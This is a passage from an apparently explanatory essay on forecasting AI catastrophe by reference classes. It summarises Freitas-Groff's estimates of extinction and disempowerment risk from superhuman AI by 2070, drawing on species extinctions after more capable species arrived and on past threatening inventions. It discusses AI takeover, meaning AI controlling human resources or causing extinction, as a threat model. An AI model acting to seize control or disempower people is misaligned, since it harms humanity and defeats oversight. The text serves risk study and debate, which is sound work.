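Claims that a danger isn't real need a reference class too. Astronomers were right that Halley's Comet was harmless, the Los Alamos physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and CERN has so far been right that its collider is safe. The survivorship objection applies to the last two successes, but all these experts based their claims on measurements or calculations. LeCun has published no equivalent for AI, so he can't cite their record as support, just as Hinton can't cite that of the chemists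 who discovered the threat to the ozone layer.

### A class without any predictions in it

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff avoided the dispute over who counts as a prophet by looking at events instead of forecasts. His most interesting reference class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent, or otherwise more capable, than those around it. He asked how often other species died out as a result.

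| Way of counting | Share that died out, or the added risk |
|---|---|
| Species of large animals after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same, averaged over the eight great ape species | 6.3% |
| The same, averaged over about 450 primate species | 0.1% |
| All mammals, projected over the next century | 15.9% |
| Island birds, for each mammal predator that people introduced | 0.6% |

The second and third rows are lower because humans are the only ape or primate known to have wiped out other species on a large scale. The first row applies if AI resembles humans, but the risk is far smaller if AI resembles clever animals in general. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate.

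After adjusting for fifty years of AI running faster than human history, he got an average of 6.7 per cent for this class. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figures, was 0.5 per cent. He also examined past inventions that had seemed threatening, none of which had caused extinction, so he used Jeffreys' prior and got between 0.6 and 6.3 per cent, depending on how he grouped them. Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases gave only about 0.005 per cent.

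Across all his classes, the estimates of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and he chose the weights himself. The expected share of human resources that AI would control was much higher, at 16 to 26 per cent on average. Based on these figures, the researchers may be more worried about the "disempowerment" half of AI Impacts' question than the extinction half.

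Choosing large animals is selective, since they suffered far worse than small ones, and scientists still debate how much a changing climate contributed to their loss. Hunting and disease may also have little in common with anything AI would do. Freitas-Groff answers that arguments about AI risk are mostly about intelligence in general, so they should apply to animals too. One clear advantage of this class over any list of doom predictions is that survivorship does not force the number of extinctions to zero, because people are still here to count the extinct mammoths and giant sloths.
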